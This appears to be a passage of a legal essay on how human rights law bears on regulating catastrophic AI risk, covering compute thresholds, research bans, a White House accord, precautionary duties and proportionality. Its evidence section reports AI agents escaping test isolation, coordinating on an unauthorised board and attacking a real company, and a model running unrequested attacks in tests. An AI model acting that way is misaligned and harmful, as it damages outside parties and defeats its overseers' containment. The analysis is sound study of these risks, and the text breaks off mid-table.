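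A court would probably ask why the threshold is set at that number, since a law may not be arbitrary. The number is a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 10^24 by the end of 2026. The Act addresses this fairly well by letting the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. A drafter elsewhere could copy these features, publish the reasons for the number and give notice of any change.

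A capability standard regulates models by the dangerous things they can do, whatever their size. For example, a statute might forbid the release of any model that could "substantially help an untrained person to make a biological weapon". But two competent laboratories might test the same model differently and disagree about whether it helps "substantially", so a court would ask how a developer could tell beforehand that releasing the model would break the law.

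Courts accept general categories, even in criminal law. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that only pharmacists could sell, although French courts had disagreed about what counted as a medicinal product. It reasoned that people can be expected to take special care over the legal risks of their own trade. A court would have little sympathy for an AI company that failed to ask whether a rule applied to it. The drafter can still make a control easier to apply by specifying the tests, the pass mark and who runs the tests, and by letting a developer obtain a binding ruling before release.

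A capability standard is better suited to decisions about release than to decisions about whether a training run may start, because before the run there is no model to test. It can also make a developer's legal position depend on other companies. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer's position may change when a competitor publishes its results. The Act's FLOP presumption makes that definition much easier to apply.

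With a delegated list, the legislature sets the purpose and experts fill in the details. The best-known model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose three schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, with different declaration and inspection rules for each schedule. An annex gives the criteria for listing. A technical change can take effect without a vote if the Executive Council recommends it and no member state objects within ninety days; otherwise all the members decide. In 2019 the members added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, the year before. The change took effect in June 2020.

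That would be slow for AI. But the delay did not leave a gap in the ban on chemical weapons, because the convention's basic prohibition covers any toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. An AI treaty could not easily copy the basic prohibition, because developers may use the same training method for a translation service and for a project to build superintelligence.

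A court would ask whether people can read the list, which criteria bind the experts, and when changes begin to apply. In a 2020 advisory opinion requested by Armenia's constitutional court, the Strasbourg court accepted that a criminal statute may refer to rules elsewhere, as long as a person who reads the two together can foresee what conduct would make them criminally liable. A list published with its criteria and a notice period for changes should pass this test. An unpublished list would meet the same objection as the orders to the prison staff.

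The MIRI draft also reverses the list, so that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. This rule is easy to defend as foreseeable, because developers can tell that any technique off the list is forbidden. In the prison case, the European Court of Human Rights considered a rule "quite explicit" when it banned letters to anyone except friends and relatives unless the minister gave permission. But the body that keeps the list needs criteria for adding to it, or its discretion is unfettered. A ban on everything not yet approved will also be much harder to justify as necessary.

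### Redrafting a ban on research towards superintelligence

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes work on better training methods that would "significantly" increase a general-purpose system's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation it needs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. States must also stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited research, and must set penalties that deter it. The draft is a treaty addressed to governments, which can fill in details when they legislate. Its wording becomes a problem if a parliament copies it into an offence without adding those details.

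None of the three adverbs has a defined measure, and the endpoint is a machine nobody has built. Researchers often cannot know how far a method will generalise until other people have tried it. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and its main experiments were on translation. The researchers could have argued in good faith that they were working on an application. A prosecutor reading the paper in 2026 would say that few papers had advanced general capabilities more. If both could be right under the same law, people cannot use that law to regulate their conduct.

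British prison authorities had a comparable power to stop "objectionable" letters. The European Court of Human Rights held that stopping letters on that ground, without an official explanation, was not in accordance with the law, and the government did not contest this finding.

The power to change the definition makes matters worse. The Coalition Technical Body may modify what counts as restricted research, and the director-general may change the boundary with immediate effect for thirty days. Researchers may ask where the boundary is, which is a useful safeguard, and national agencies must keep them informed. But the article does not require changes to be published before they apply, set scientific criteria for them or give researchers a right of appeal.

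A redrafted national law might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative.

1. Nobody may carry out an activity listed in the schedule without a licence. A person who knowingly does so commits an offence.
2. The schedule lists experiments using more than 10^21 FLOP in total that aim to reduce the computation a general-purpose model needs to reach a stated score on named public tests.
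3. The minister may add an activity only if a scientific panel finds, in published reasons, that it could halve that computation or hide a training run from inspectors.
4. An addition takes effect thirty days after publication and lapses after a year unless parliament approves it.
5. In an urgent case, the minister may order an activity to stop at once, for up to thirty days. Only a person who continues after receiving the order commits an offence.
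6. The agency must say within three weeks whether planned work needs a licence. A person who relies on its answer commits no offence, and anyone affected by a decision may appeal to a court.

A single H100 running at half its theoretical low-precision speed would take about twelve days to reach 10^21 FLOP. A researcher can calculate that before starting, and can look up the tests. An accidental discovery is not a crime, although the state could require the researcher to report it. The minister can still act overnight, but cannot make an experiment an offence after it has been carried out.

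The redraft covers less as a result. It would have missed the transformer, whose largest version in the 2017 paper took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, roughly a fortieth of the limit. It also misses ideas worked out on paper. Parliament could lower the limit, but the redraft would then cover more student projects, and whether that is necessary is a separate step of the test. MIRI's vague wording would cover nearly everything its drafters fear, but as a criminal offence it would probably not survive a legal challenge long enough to be enforced.

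### The White House accord and official pressure

A government can also seek the same result without a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. The accord followed a June order for a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

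The accord appears to have acquired no legal basis by early December 2026, though it now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

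As with a voluntary pause, it matters whether a company signed freely or because officials threatened it. Human rights bodies have not settled a detailed test for such threats, but the US Supreme Court offered a usable one under American constitutional law in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The test is whether, in context, people could reasonably understand an official's conduct as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. Relevant factors are the official's tone and powers over the target, any mention of consequences, and how the target understood the message.

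By that standard, a president who urges laboratories to hire auditors is only persuading them. Trump came closer to coercion in a post of 8 October, which said the White House considers people who say "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. If an agency then cancelled a contract because the contractor kept using the old term, the contractor would have a strong case that the state had restricted its expression. The executive order on terminology would not give the agency a legal basis for that restriction, because it imposes no obligations on private parties.

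The signatories have reason to heed official requests. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's approval to sell advanced chips in China. Lau and colleagues also report that in November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Justice Department has set up a task force whose work includes guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). None of this proves coercion, but the accord would be less voluntary if prosecutors began to treat compliance with it as a reason for leniency.

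Once pressure amounts to an interference with a right, the government will usually lose on legality because it has no published rule to cite, nothing limits the official's discretion, and the laboratory has nowhere to appeal. Citing the export statute would not help much, because the power to refuse a chip licence does not authorise the government to stop a training run.

Congress could not fix the problem by enacting the accord word for word either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text prescribes no single testing method. The text also calls for companies to ensure that their models do not gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. This is a sensible goal for an engineering team, but a law that made failure an offence would punish a company for its model's unintended access without specifying which precautions were enough. A statute would have to specify which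 models it covers, what the auditor must check and who hears an appeal.

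## Showing that an uncertain catastrophic threat is real enough

Even with a permitted aim and a clear law, a government must show a real danger to justify restricting rights. A court may have to decide whether an uncertain threat obliges a state to act, or whether it entitles the state to restrict somebody's rights. People who argue about AI often treat these as one question, but they differ in who has to prove the danger. A citizen who thinks her government is ignoring the threat has to show that it is serious enough to create a duty to act. If a researcher complains that the government suppressed his paper, the government has to show the danger. Weak evidence can therefore defeat the citizen in one case and the government in the other. Where the evidence is strong enough to justify a restriction but too weak to create a duty, the state may act but does not have to.

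Law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument depends on how far courts and UN experts have moved from requiring immediate danger towards accepting that principle.

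### Cases that required an immediate danger

The older standard comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a shooting in London. According to the judgment, as reproduced on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, a teacher named Paget-Lewis became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, photographed him, gave him presents and took his name. The school told the police in the spring of 1987. Over the following months somebody repeatedly vandalised the family's home and property, and in December Paget-Lewis's car collided with one carrying another boy. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed the boy's father, Ali.

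In Osman v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state breaches its duty to protect life if the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. It rejected the British government's argument that a breach requires gross negligence or wilful disregard. But it said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it found no breach of the duty in this case. A psychiatrist had seen Paget-Lewis, the teacher who later shot Ahmet Osman and his father, three times and found no mental illness, and his threats had not clearly been aimed at the Osmans.

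The court added that the police must respect other people's rights while they protect life. It would not criticise them for failing to arrest Paget-Lewis or search his home when they reasonably believed they lacked grounds for suspicion.

The European Court of Human Rights set a stricter test in a nuclear power case, *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). The case concerned ten people who lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg power station, whose operator wanted to renew its licence indefinitely and raise output by 10%. The residents submitted expert opinions and argued that the plant had irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government dismissed all of the more than 28,000 objections and extended the licence to the end of 2002. No court could review that decision.

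By twelve votes to eight, the Strasbourg court held that the residents had no right to a court hearing either, because they had not shown that they themselves faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the dissenters, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could use a legal remedy. The authorities had already given the residents iodine tablets in case of an accident. He also pointed out that the residents were asking for a chance to prove the danger before a court, which they had never had.

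The court reached the same result three years later in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland*, about another Swiss nuclear plant. The neighbours had a technical report, but it did not show a specific and imminent danger, according to the court's information note on the legal research site Lexploria. The court also resisted the idea that judges, rather than governments, should make the final decision on whether a power station runs. The majority wanted the applicants' arguments to be "sufficiently tenable", according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Neither nuclear case decided what the right to life requires, since both were about access to a court.

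A complaint about nuclear tests is the closest precedent for AI. On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out underground tests on Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in the South Pacific. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 645/1995* (1996), residents of Tahiti complained that this violated their rights to life and privacy. They feared, among other things, that more explosions would weaken the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. The difficult issue, listed with others in the law report *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1999), was whether people living near the test area were victims of a violation at all.

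The UN Human Rights Committee thought the complainants had not shown that the threat was real enough, and its *Selected decisions* lists the complaint as inadmissible. The committee observed that scientists disagreed about the risk of a catastrophic accident and that it could not establish who was right. It did not say an accident was impossible, and it repeated its view that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to life. A complaint today that a government had let companies build uncontrollable AI could fail for the same reason.

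### The move towards precaution

In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse buried the shacks below it. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about methane two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that a state must license, supervise and otherwise regulate dangerous activities before anything goes wrong.

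Druzin and colleagues cite the case as support for a duty to deal with threats that have not yet materialised. The case does require preventive rules, but the evidence of danger was strong. The authorities had a report about the specific rubbish tip and gas involved, and the court found that they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk.

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) involved more doubt. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare gave way and released water containing cyanide into the rivers. A father and son who lived nearby complained that the plant's pollution had worsened the son's asthma. They could not prove this, but they won because Romania had not properly assessed the plant's risks or informed the public about them. The court referred to the precautionary principle, but it decided the case under the right to private and family life, so the judgment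 only indirectly supports a duty under the right to life.

In General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to act with due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The comment endorses a precautionary approach but, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, does so in a passage about the environment. Its discussion of AI is mainly a warning about autonomous weapons, so applying the precautionary passage to a rogue AI system requires an argument by analogy.

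The committee has since been more cautious. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had done too little about rising seas that were destroying their low-lying islands. They expected the islands to become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years. The committee found violations of their rights to private and family life and to their culture, but a majority rejected the claim about the right to life because Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. The case supports Druzin and colleagues' point that the committee will consider a threat more than a decade away. But they cite it on the right to life, and the islanders lost that claim partly because the threat was so far off.

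In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women argued before the Strasbourg court that heatwaves put them at particular risk and that Switzerland's climate policy was inadequate. The court agreed by sixteen votes to one, because Switzerland had missed earlier targets and had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions. It decided the case under the right to private life, but explained that under the right to life, a "real and imminent" risk can mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in time to the harm. The court rejected the individual complaints of four women because they had not shown that their personal exposure was sufficiently intense.

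The European Court of Human Rights went furthest in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned waste across ninety municipalities in Campania, where about 2.9 million people live. Italy had known since at least the 1990s and had responded slowly. The court found a violation of the right to life and gave Italy two years to carry out a comprehensive plan. Residents did not have to prove that the waste had made them ill, and uncertainty about its precise health effects did not excuse the state's delay.

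This departs greatly from the Mühleberg judgment. A population can now count as at risk without proof that a particular resident will soon be harmed. But people already knew that dioxins and heavy metals are poisonous, and the waste was in the ground. The uncertainty was about who would fall ill, with what and how often.

### The argument for a duty to regulate existential AI risk

Druzin and colleagues build their case in seven steps.

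1. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity with extinction, but the risk is not zero and the harm would be total.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm may be serious or irreversible.
3. That principle belongs to general international law, so it applies outside environmental law.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
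5. The right to life obliges states to protect people against private companies, and against dangers that no human controls.
6. Courts and UN bodies already extend this duty to grave threats that remain uncertain.
7. States must therefore assess the risk from AI, legislate against it and supervise the people who develop it.

States have a well-established duty to protect life from private companies and non-human threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters such as mudslides, so it would be strange if it did not also cover threats from machines. The duty also extends in some form to people abroad, although its limits there are disputed.

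The status of the precautionary principle is much less secure. Druzin and colleagues cite in its support treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, and European Union rulings on public health. But they also cite a 2006 WTO panel, which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as part of general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who limits its place in general international law to the environment.

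Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle creates duties. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even where scientific evidence is insufficient. James Crawford, a leading textbook writer and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, gave a weaker version, in which the principle justifies precautionary regulation. The weaker version is enough for a government that wants to control AI, but a citizen who wants to force a reluctant government to do so needs the stronger one.

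Opponents of AI regulation object that its costs are certain and the catastrophe is speculative. John McGinnis argues that rules aimed at existential risk would hold back a technology with extraordinary benefits, and that regulators should wait until they know more. He draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is paralysing because both regulation and inaction carry risks.

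Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for cases like this one. His "anti-catastrophe principle" accepts precaution when people face "a potentially catastrophic risk to which probabilities cannot be assigned". In those cases he favours a large margin of safety. He asks regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve it, but doesn't require them to prove first that the benefits exceed the costs.

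Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle is a good answer to critics who cite him against any AI rule, but it does not create a legal duty. It is one scholar's policy advice, and no human rights court has adopted it. Whether a government can rely on it also depends on how the government describes its evidence. If officials say that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, they have assigned a probability and must explain why ordinary risk assessment is not enough. If they say that nobody can estimate the chance, they need some other reason to treat the catastrophe as more than a bare possibility, because almost any new technology could conceivably cause a disaster.

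Their evidence for the threat also needs to be used carefully. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from another survey in the same footnote. If a government copied the sentence into a court filing, the other side could easily challenge the attribution.

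Another proposal, from Druzin and colleagues, is that AI developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information. This would help states more than the law probably allows. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a precautionary approach as reversing it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. A licensing law can still require a developer to supply safety evidence, but if the developer complains that the law restricts its staff's rights, the state has to justify the law.

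### From climate change to AI

Much of the argument relies on an analogy with climate change, because human rights bodies have dealt most fully with large, slow and widely shared dangers in climate cases. The analogy is weakest on causation. In the Swiss climate case, the court relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports a near-consensus that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Nothing comparable supports the claim that more capable AI would escape human control and kill people. Druzin and colleagues themselves class this as a threat whose existence scientists dispute, which they distinguish from a known risk of unknown likelihood.

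They answer that climate science was once less settled too. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". He was right about the danger, and his argument applies with more force to AI, since a mistake that killed everyone could not be corrected. But he was asking governments to negotiate a treaty, and governments may act before a court could order them to. Human rights judges found a breach of a climate duty decades later, after the science had become much stronger.

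How well the analogy works depends on the harm. Everyone accepts that a virus can cause a pandemic and that malicious code can shut down a hospital. The dispute there is about how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could already do, which resembles the uncertainty about the waste in Campania. A hostile takeover by AI is closer to the collapse of the Pacific atolls, where scientists disputed whether it could happen at all.

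Romania breached its duty by failing to assess the risk properly and tell the public. A state arguably has a similar duty over AI even while experts disagree, because disagreement is a reason to investigate. It could meet that duty by testing models, requiring reports of serious incidents and paying people who understand the technology. The cases do not support a duty to ban large training runs, since courts leave governments a choice of means and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation open. Courts would need much firmer evidence to require one particular measure.

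### The threat a state must prove before it restricts expression

Paragraph 35 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34, as quoted by the Global Network Initiative, requires a state that restricts expression to demonstrate "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat". The state must also show that its action is necessary and proportionate, in particular by establishing "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

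The committee had applied a similar standard in *Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004). South Korea had convicted an artist over a painting called *Rice Planting*, which the authorities regarded as favourable to North Korea. Although the country faced a heavily armed enemy, the government had not explained what danger this painting created, so the committee found that the conviction violated freedom of expression.

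A government that cites AI risk in general would make the same mistake. Suppose it suppresses a paper that gives a tested method for making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals. It can say what the threat is, which pages create it and how a reader could use them. It would have more trouble doing this for a paper on cutting the cost of training language models by a fifth. To connect that paper to a catastrophe, it has to assume that laboratories adopt the method, spend the savings on larger models, make those models dangerously capable and then lose control of them. Each step is possible, but at every stage the harm depends on other people's decisions.

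Paragraph 35 does not require certainty. A threat can be precise and still uncertain, as when a test finds that a model completes a particular attack in three runs out of ten. The word "immediate" can be read as describing the connection between the expression and the threat, so the harm itself need not come soon. A virus recipe, for example, creates a threat on the day it appears, even if nobody uses it for five years. The text supports this reading, but the committee has not applied it to anything like AI. Under this reading, a government can restrict expression because of a distant harm if it can show a short causal path from the expression to the harm. To declare an emergency, however, a government must show that the danger itself is actual or imminent.

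The standard applies to expression. Rules about products and trade face a softer one, as several cases collected by Druzin and colleagues show. The WTO's Appellate Body has let governments rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows restrictions before the seriousness of a health risk is fully apparent, if studies are inconclusive, the possible harm to public health is real, and the measures are objective and non-discriminatory. These rulings would help a government defend a ban on selling an AI product against a trade complaint, but they do not resolve a human rights complaint from a person who wants to publish.

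Compute monitoring falls between the two. Its effects on expression are mostly indirect, so the "direct and immediate connection" is harder to establish, as the Global Network Initiative notes. A register of every large data centre can also hardly be individualised, because its purpose is to find the few that matter. This gives governments another reason to defend the register under privacy law and reserve paragraph 35 for orders against particular papers or people.

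### Whether a duty to protect life lowers the standard

A state might argue that paragraph 35 cannot apply in full when lives are at stake. If a state must act on reasonably foreseeable threats, but may restrict expression only when there is a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, it could be obliged to take a measure that it is forbidden to take. The state would argue that the drafters cannot have intended this, and that freedom of expression should give way because the UN Human Rights Committee calls life the supreme right.

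The Osman judgment is a strong reply. The court limited the duty to protect life to reasonable measures within the authorities' powers, and it required the police to respect other people's rights. When Ali Osman's family listed searches and arrests that might have saved him, the court accepted that the police had lacked grounds for them. The duty did not authorise police action without enough evidence to support it. A state is in much the same position when it declines to suppress a paper because it cannot connect the paper to a threat.

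The conflict is also rarer than it looks, because states can usually take useful measures without restricting expression. They can fund safety research, stockpile vaccines, protect the computers that run power grids and question AI companies about their tests. These measures may affect other rights, such as a company's confidentiality, but they do not stop anyone from publishing. A government that has tried none of them cannot easily claim that it had no alternative to censorship.

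A real conflict could still arise if there were credible but incomplete evidence that publishing a method would let any competent team build a system that could escape control. The positive obligation should then strengthen the state's aim, since the state is protecting a right that it has a duty to protect. It should also give the danger more weight when a court compares probability and severity with the harm to the researcher. It is also why the state need not wait for proof that the disaster will happen. But the state must still identify the method and explain how publication leads to the threat.

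If a foreseeable risk to life were enough to relax paragraph 35, the paragraph would offer little protection where governments most want to censor. Governments can link many kinds of expression to somebody's death, including criticism of vaccines, reporting on the police and calls to demonstrate, and some governments would invoke the right to life in bad faith.

### The evidence a state could present in late 2026

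The best evidence of danger from AI systems themselves is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 11–13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into its systems during a test of hacking ability. METR, an independent organisation that studies what AI models can do, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

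Druzin and colleagues distinguish a failure of alignment, in which an AI pursues ends its makers do not want, from a failure of control, in which its makers cannot stop it. They regard the combination as catastrophic. The July attack showed both failures briefly and on a small scale. The agents attacked a real company outside the test, and OpenAI did not find out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

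A government can use the attack to show that containment during testing is a present problem. The attack does not show that AI systems want power or would resist a determined attempt to shut them down. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring system worked. A court could accept the incident as good grounds for strict security rules on tests and still question its relevance to a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

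In September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported test results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, and the result without filters is weak evidence of how often the public version would do this. But the finding specifies a model, a behaviour and a frequency, so it comes close to the precision that paragraph 35 requires.

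To rely on the right to life, the state also has to connect hacking to deaths, which it can do without speculation. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. Such attacks could become more common even if AI models do not become much more capable. It is less certain whether AI could bring down essential services across a whole country.

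The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of demonstrating a threat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory, found that novices with access to AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a set of core tasks than novices with only the internet. Those models were about a year old by summer 2026, so the trial does not settle whether newer ones would help. A state should include both findings in its evidence, and it has a stronger case for safeguards against misuse than for banning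 a model because of its size.

The international report judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, so a government should check whether the assessment of current systems still holds before quoting it. The attack makes some of the steps towards a loss of control easier to believe, but the last step, from escaping a test to defeating every human attempt to regain control, remains conjecture.

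Surveys of experts cannot fill that gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest, surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. Respondents asked about the narrower case in which this happens because people cannot control AI gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers depended on the wording or on who received each question. The answers are evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, enough to rebut the claim that it is science fiction, but a court could not treat either figure as a measurement.

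The file should also include the strongest dissent. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the scenarios behind a 2024 California AI safety bill as nightmares with "no basis in reality". Since the Hugging Face attack, that claim is hard to defend for scenarios in which agents escape a test, but it is still a fair challenge to predictions of extinction. If the government leaves such criticism out, its opponents will raise it in court, and a judge may then doubt that the rest of the file is complete.

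AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Officials may not know how often a model breaks its restrictions during training, or how quickly staff notice. The state already has enough evidence to require companies to report this, because a duty to report test results interferes with rights far less than a ban on research. If the reports show that these breaches are becoming more frequent or harder to stop, the government can cite specific evidence when it asks for a stricter control. It will have less reason to ask for one if breaches are becoming rarer or easier to stop.

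## Testing necessity and proportionality when the stakes are extreme

Once a government has shown that a danger from AI is real enough, it still has to justify the control it chose. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), on freedom of movement, requires a restriction to be appropriate to its protective purpose, the least intrusive instrument that might achieve that purpose, and proportionate to the interest it protects. *General Comment No. 34* repeats these requirements almost word for word for freedom of expression.

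### Whether the measure helps and whether a milder one would do

Most restrictions pass the first step easily, because a measure only has to reduce the danger, but some AI controls might not. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 used MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering medicines, and reversed the setting that steers it away from toxic molecules. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would not have stopped them. If a government defends such a ban as protection against chemical attacks by people with tools like this one, the ban fails at the first step, however terrible the attacks would be. Requiring chemical suppliers to screen their orders would help, because an attacker would still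 have to make the chemical. A national control may also achieve little if other countries carry on as before.

The second step compares the control with milder ones that would work about as well. Murray suggests asking what a measure adds to the methods a state already has. In his example, facial recognition at a border might add a lot against a trained terrorist with false papers, but officials first need a decent photograph of the terrorist. For an AI model, the comparison may depend on how people access it. If they can use it only through the developer's servers, filters and checks on users may prevent most of the misuse that a ban would prevent. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove the filters. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

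The comparison should include each measure's effect on harmless people. Anderljung and Hazell propose a "targetedness ratio", which compares a measure's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use. Part of it is the chance of catching a real misuse divided by the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent use. In one of their examples, an OpenAI tool for detecting machine-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of nearly three to one. If only one text in a hundred is machine-written, then out of 10,000 texts the tool flags 26 written by machines and 891 written by people. Dangerous training runs are presumably much rarer than that, so a control that is bad at telling them from harmless ones will almost entirely affect people who pose no danger.

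At the third step, the state has to justify the burden that remains after it has chosen the mildest effective measure. The UN Human Rights Committee once accepted a Canadian decision to move a teacher to a non-teaching job for publishing material hostile to a religious community. The transfer protected schoolchildren and left him with work. Similarly, taking a researcher off one hazardous project restricts her much less than shutting her out of the field.

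Whatever their benefit, restrictions may not impair the essence of a right or reverse the relation between the rule and the exception, the committee says. Officials must also respect proportionality in individual decisions, decide quickly and give reasons. For example, the committee thinks a state may not stop someone from leaving the country merely because he holds "State secrets", though it may keep people out of military zones. An AI engineer who knows how a laboratory trains its models is in much the same position as the holder of secrets. To keep her in the country, the government needs evidence about what she is likely to do, beyond her job title.

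### How the Strasbourg court defers on preventive health measures

The European Court of Human Rights considers milder alternatives when it assesses proportionality, and it expressly asked about them in a case on Russian telephone surveillance. But it does not always require the mildest one, because it allows states a margin of appreciation, which the UN Human Rights Committee rejects for freedom of expression.

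In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Czech law that requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. In 2003 the authorities fined Pavel Vavřička 3,000 korunas, about €110 with costs, because his two teenagers had not been vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. Five other applicants were children who had lost or never obtained a preschool place because they were unvaccinated. The court found no violation of the right to private life, by sixteen votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination*, 2021).

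The court allowed a wide margin because European states agreed that vaccination works but disagreed about whether to compel it, and because Czech doctors could not vaccinate anyone by force. It also considered the state's positive obligation to protect life and health when it found a pressing social need. A group intervening in the case listed fifteen European countries without compulsory vaccination, which suggests that a milder policy was at least conceivable. The judges replied that the "notional availability of less intrusive means" did not change their conclusion. They were deciding only whether the Czech authorities had stayed within their margin. Under the UN committee's wording, the government would have had to explain why persuasion would not work in the Czech Republic. It might have been able to, since its experts feared that vaccination rates would fall.

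Governments that want to control AI will be tempted to cite the case, but only some of its features carry over.

| The Czech vaccination duty | AI controls |
|---|---|
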